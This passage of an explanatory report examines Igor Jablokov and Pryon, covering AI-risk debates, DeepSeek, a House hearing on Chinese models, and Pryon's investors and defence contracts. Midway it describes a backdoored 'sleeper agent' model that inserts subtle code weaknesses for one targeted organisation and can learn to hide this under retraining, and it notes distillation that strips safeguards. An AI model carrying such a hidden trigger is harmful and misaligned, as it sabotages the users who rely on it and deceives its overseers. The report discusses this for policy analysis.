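*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a better-developed account of extreme risk. Amodei partly agrees with Jablokov, writing that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", and on the societies that govern it, but he has different choices in mind. Whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and on how well the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can inspect its internal workings, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. A very small company that sells no advertising could still fail at all of these.

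Amodei therefore wants the law to cover every company at the frontier. His proposals include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the labs, and a limit on how fast companies use AI to build stronger AI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already argued that government should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. These rules would probably not affect Pryon, which answers part of Jablokov's worry about newcomers. They would still burden a newcomer that wanted to build a frontier model.

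Some critics think good conduct by AI developers may not be enough to make AI safe. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts with little argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, a sufficiently capable system is dangerous even if its builder is careful, and choosing a more trustworthy supplier would not remove the danger.

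Jablokov and Amodei both have a commercial interest in their arguments. Pryon, which Jablokov founded and PitchBook valued at around $410 million in 2023, gains whenever a buyer decides not to trust its larger rivals. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Axios had predicted in June that people would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance, and Jablokov makes the same accusation against big companies. These motives are a reason to check the arguments, but they don't determine whether Jablokov's claims about market power and data collection are true.

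His answer on extreme risk has a different weakness. In the AI News interview, he answers a question about uncontrolled AI by pointing to attribution, which helps readers catch hallucinations but can't reveal what a system is trying to achieve. His vocabulary may partly explain this answer. On Triangle Tweener Talks, he says "the alignment problem" is what listeners know as hallucinations, while researchers normally use the phrase for the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

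It can even make misuse easier. Suppose an employee with a grudge asks how to shut down a power station's safety system, and the software finds the correct procedure in a maintenance manual. The employee can use the highlighted page to confirm that the instructions will work. Pryon's permission checks might stop this employee, but not one whose job requires access to the manual.

Other parts of Pryon's design limit the danger more than attribution does. Software that only answers questions from a fixed set of files, and leaves every decision to a person, has few ways to get out of control. Buying it is sensible for a business that needs nothing more powerful, but that choice doesn't limit what a frontier lab or the person in the garage builds.

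## DeepSeek, competition with China and work with government

The companies Jablokov warned about in 2023 were American. In January 2025 a Chinese company, DeepSeek, released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had introduced four months earlier, and Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* puts its price at about 4% of o1's. R1 was also open-weight, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run it.

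DeepSeek had reported spending only $5.6 million to train V3, the model it released just before R1. Until then, investors had expected AI to need vast numbers of expensive chips, which American companies were best placed to buy. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* explains that this advantage might not exist if DeepSeek could do without the best chips. On 27 January shares in the chip designer Nvidia fell 18%, a loss of $589 billion in market value, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. The shares rose about 9% the next day.

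The $5.6 million was less surprising than it seemed because it covered only the final training run, not staff, earlier experiments or the chips. Just Security also estimates that, at the industry's normal rate of improvement, a final run for a model as good as GPT-4 should have cost about $3 million by then.

### "Absolutely overstated"

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen described DeepSeek as AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that convinced many Americans in 1957 that they were falling behind. Jablokov told Business North Carolina that this was "absolutely overstated" and that "Marc likes to post tweets". He would rather everybody studied the risks and opportunities quietly.

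This judgement of the technology holds up well. R1 caught up with an American model but did not pass it, and V3's low cost followed an existing trend. Ifri (2025), a French research institute, also finds the Sputnik comparison superficial. It argues that DeepSeek's nationality caused the alarm, since hardly anyone noticed when American researchers built a reasoning model of similar quality for less than $50. But the $50 paid only for a last round of training on top of a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already built, which weakens the example.

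The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that DeepSeek caught up within months, so no lab can expect to keep a lasting lead, and that China was becoming the world leader in open-source AI. China's rise in open-source AI turned out to be more important than the price of a training run, but Jablokov's remarks don't address it.

Studying the risks quietly also leaves users unwarned. CSIS reports that Cisco tested DeepSeek's model and found that it blocked none of the harmful prompts. Publishing a result like that shows criminals which model to use, but it also warns a hospital that is about to install it.

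Jablokov himself complained to the magazine that DeepSeek "essentially pulled the same stunt as OpenAI" by copying creative people's work. It is fair to treat the Chinese and American companies alike on copying, but the comparison works less well for private data, because DeepSeek stores its users' data in China, where the law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence agencies. Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked the app or banned it from government devices, according to CSIS, and NASA and the US Navy told their staff not to use it.

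Jablokov does not appear to have said publicly whether the United States should restrict chip exports to China or whether American companies should build on Chinese models. In his nearest comment, on Triangle Tweener Talks, he guesses that one in three social media interactions is "state sponsored nonsense", without naming a state or giving a source.

### Chinese models in American software

Open-weight models are harder to deal with than apps because a company can download a model, rename it and build it into a product. At a House hearing on 4 June 2026, the subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, warned that Chinese models could become "the default foundation of the global digital economy" (transcript in Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026). Ogles worried most about tools that write software,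 since a flaw in the model could spread to every program it helps to write.

Running such a model on-premises keeps the company's data from reaching China, which solves the problem that led governments to ban the app. It does not remove anything the developer trained into the model. Just Security describes two possibilities, censorship and a "sleeper agent". Some censorship remained even in the downloadable version of DeepSeek's model. A sleeper agent is a model that writes secure code for most users but inserts subtle weaknesses when a particular organisation uses it. Anthropic's researchers have shown that someone could build one, and that trying to train the behaviour away can teach the model to hide it better.

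Jablokov's usual remedy is attribution, which lets a technician compare a pump setting with the page it came from. Attribution would not help much here because new code has no source page.

Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, told the subcommittee that American firms use Chinese models anyway because they perform best among the models a firm can download and adapt. He said the United States had no open-weight models at the frontier and that the government should pay for some. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, came closest to Jablokov's even-handedness, arguing that without stronger privacy laws, American models threaten people's liberties too.

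The hearing also dealt with copying from American labs. Chris Meserole, who directs an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, explained that foreign developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. This passes on the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. Jablokov would presumably reply that the American labs had already used other people's work without permission. Even if he is right, a copied model that will help with a cyberattack endangers people who have no part in that dispute.

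Meserole estimated that foreign models had once trailed American ones by 12 to 18 months and that the gap had shrunk to between four and six months. In early December 2026 the best open-weight models were still Chinese and still some months behind the strongest American models. A few months matter a great deal to someone defending a power grid against new attacks, but much less to a company that wants answers from its own manuals, so many businesses will accept the delay in return for a cheap model that they control.

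A customer whose machines have no outside connection usually can't use a model that runs in its developer's cloud. If Pryon's own models aren't good enough for the job, the strongest alternative may be a Chinese model, which a military customer is unlikely to accept.

At the hearing, Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said he had been asking expert panels for over a year whether selling advanced AI chips to China was a good idea, and that no witness had said yes. After DeepSeek's release, Just Security had similarly argued that the company would have gone further with more chips and that Washington should therefore tighten its export controls.

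### Fellowships and advice

Jablokov's interest in national security began after the Yap sale. He says on Triangle Tweener Talks that he was afraid of being typecast as an AI person, "like Jim Carrey and the Pet Detective", and made a hard turn toward security. According to Business North Carolina, he won an Eisenhower Fellowship in 2013 and a Truman fellowship focused on national security in 2014. He used the Eisenhower fellowship, whose programme was chaired by former secretary of state Colin Powell, to study startups in the Middle East. Both fellowships concerned the role of entrepreneurs and venture capital in national security, according to his Potomac Institute biography.

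He now sits on the Board of Regents of the institute, a think tank near Washington that works on science and security. The same biography lists him as a member of the North Carolina AI Leadership Council, which advises the governor and state agencies. Business North Carolina places him on Governor Josh Stein's "science advisory team", which may be a looser name for the same council.

Jablokov also served on the governor's transition team. On the podcast he suggests a tax credit for people who invest in young companies and asks why the state didn't make new data centres share some of their chips with local startups. Both ideas might help North Carolina, but they would also favour companies like his.

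His contact with federal agencies is harder to assess. "We're back-channelling to a mess of government agencies," he says in the interview that AUS AI Hub reprinted, adding that Pryon tells them about the risks of generative AI. He doesn't name the agencies. Many of the risks he lists in that interview are faults Pryon says its product avoids, so the advice also promotes the product. The advice may still be right, but officials would want to hear it from someone else as well. There is no known record of Jablokov testifying before Congress.

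### JD Vance and the investors

Jablokov's best-known connection in government is JD Vance, now the vice president. Jablokov says on the podcast that Vance, then a stranger, phoned him after Pryon's first funding round and offered to help run the company, join its board and find more investors.

Accounts differ on where Vance was working. Business North Carolina puts him at Mithril Capital, Peter Thiel's investment firm, and reports that Mithril invested in Pryon in 2019. Jablokov says on the podcast that Vance was with Steve Case, the co-founder of AOL, and the other evidence supports him. Fortune (2024) reports that Vance moved from Mithril to Case's firm, Revolution, in 2017 and managed its Rise of the Rest Seed Fund. Pryon (2019) announced that this fund led its $20 million round in June 2019, and did not mention Mithril. Jablokov is therefore right that Vance "led our Series A round"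 in the sense that Vance's fund did, although he later wrote that Breyer Capital co-led it.

The Potomac Institute biography misattributes the next round, $100 million raised in 2023, to "JD Vance's Rise of the US Innovative TechnologyRest Fund", which looks like two drafts of a sentence run together. In his letter announcing the round, published by Pryon, Jablokov confirms that Thomas Tull's US Innovative Technology Fund led it. Rise of the Rest only took part. Vance had left that fund by January 2020 to start his own firm, as Axios' *J.D. Vance launches VC fund for startups beyond Silicon Valley* (2020) reports.

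"J.D. was a huge help," Jablokov told Business North Carolina. He credits Vance with bringing in Jim Breyer, an early investor in Facebook. Fortune's *What you need to know about J.D. Vance's VC career* (2024) cites an earlier Business Insider article that called Vance's time at Rise of the Rest unremarkable and quoted an investor who couldn't recall anyone there bragging about what Vance had brought to the fund. Both accounts could be true, since an introduction that changes a startup's prospects can go almost unnoticed at a $150 million fund. Business North Carolina reports that Vance spent two years on Pryon's board before his election to the Senate in 2022. The 2019 announcement and Jablokov's letter don't name him.

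Tull's fund brought Pryon closer to the defence industry. It backs companies that sell to both businesses and government, and it had already invested in the military technology companies Anduril and Shield AI, according to Axios' *Raleigh AI startup Pryon raises $100 million* (2023). An unnamed source told Axios that the round valued Pryon at between $500 million and $750 million. PitchBook's figure of about $410 million would be consistent with that range if it excluded the money raised in the round.

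### Pryon's defence work

Pryon's first federal customer was the Air Force's Digital Transformation Office. Together they built DTO Wingman, a chatbot on the office's public website that answers questions about Air Force publications and federal regulations. Carahsoft, which sells Pryon's software to government, says the chatbot covers 150,000 pages and works in more than 80 languages.

In Pryon's *Implementing Federal GenAI Solutions (Expert Q&A)*, the company's head of federal solutions says Pryon had never built a chatbot for a website before this project. The first version was slow, and its answers were often correct but not detailed enough to satisfy users. Pryon says it has since fixed these problems and added tools that write reports and emails.

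Another Pryon chatbot answers questions about the government's purchasing rules. It belongs to Tradewinds, a programme that the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, runs to speed up its adoption of AI. Tradewinds' *AI Acquisition Assistant* says the tool does better on general questions about regulations than on specific situations. This is one of the few public judgements of Pryon's software by a customer, though it is not a proper test. One would expect this weakness in a retrieval tool, which can search for the rule on competitive bidding, but whether a particular purchase can skip the bidding depends on facts that may not be in any document.

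Tradewinds also warns that the chatbot still needs a security approval and is not authorised for sensitive data. Pryon's *AI in Defense and Intelligence* advertises much more, including software for classified systems and support for intelligence analysts. The visible military uses are mostly office work, such as looking up policies and preparing contracts, though classified work would be hard to see from outside. The most sensitive use that Carahsoft describes is at the Internal Revenue Service, where criminal investigators use a Pryon chatbot to search and summarise case files.

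Pryon's known federal contracts are small, totaling roughly $3.65 million. Sweetspot's *PRYON INCORPORATED*, a tally of federal awards, counts about $1.65 million from the Navy and an office that supports the Pentagon. It seems to omit an Army research award from April 2026, worth up to $1,999,595 over 18 months, which HigherGov lists in *Definitive Contract W5170126CA110* (2026). The true total is probably higher, because the Air Force is missing from Sweetspot's list of Pryon's main federal customers and may have bought through a reseller.

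Jablokov told Business North Carolina that he and Vance are still in touch. There is no public evidence that their contact has helped Pryon win federal work, and the Army received six bids for the award it gave the company.
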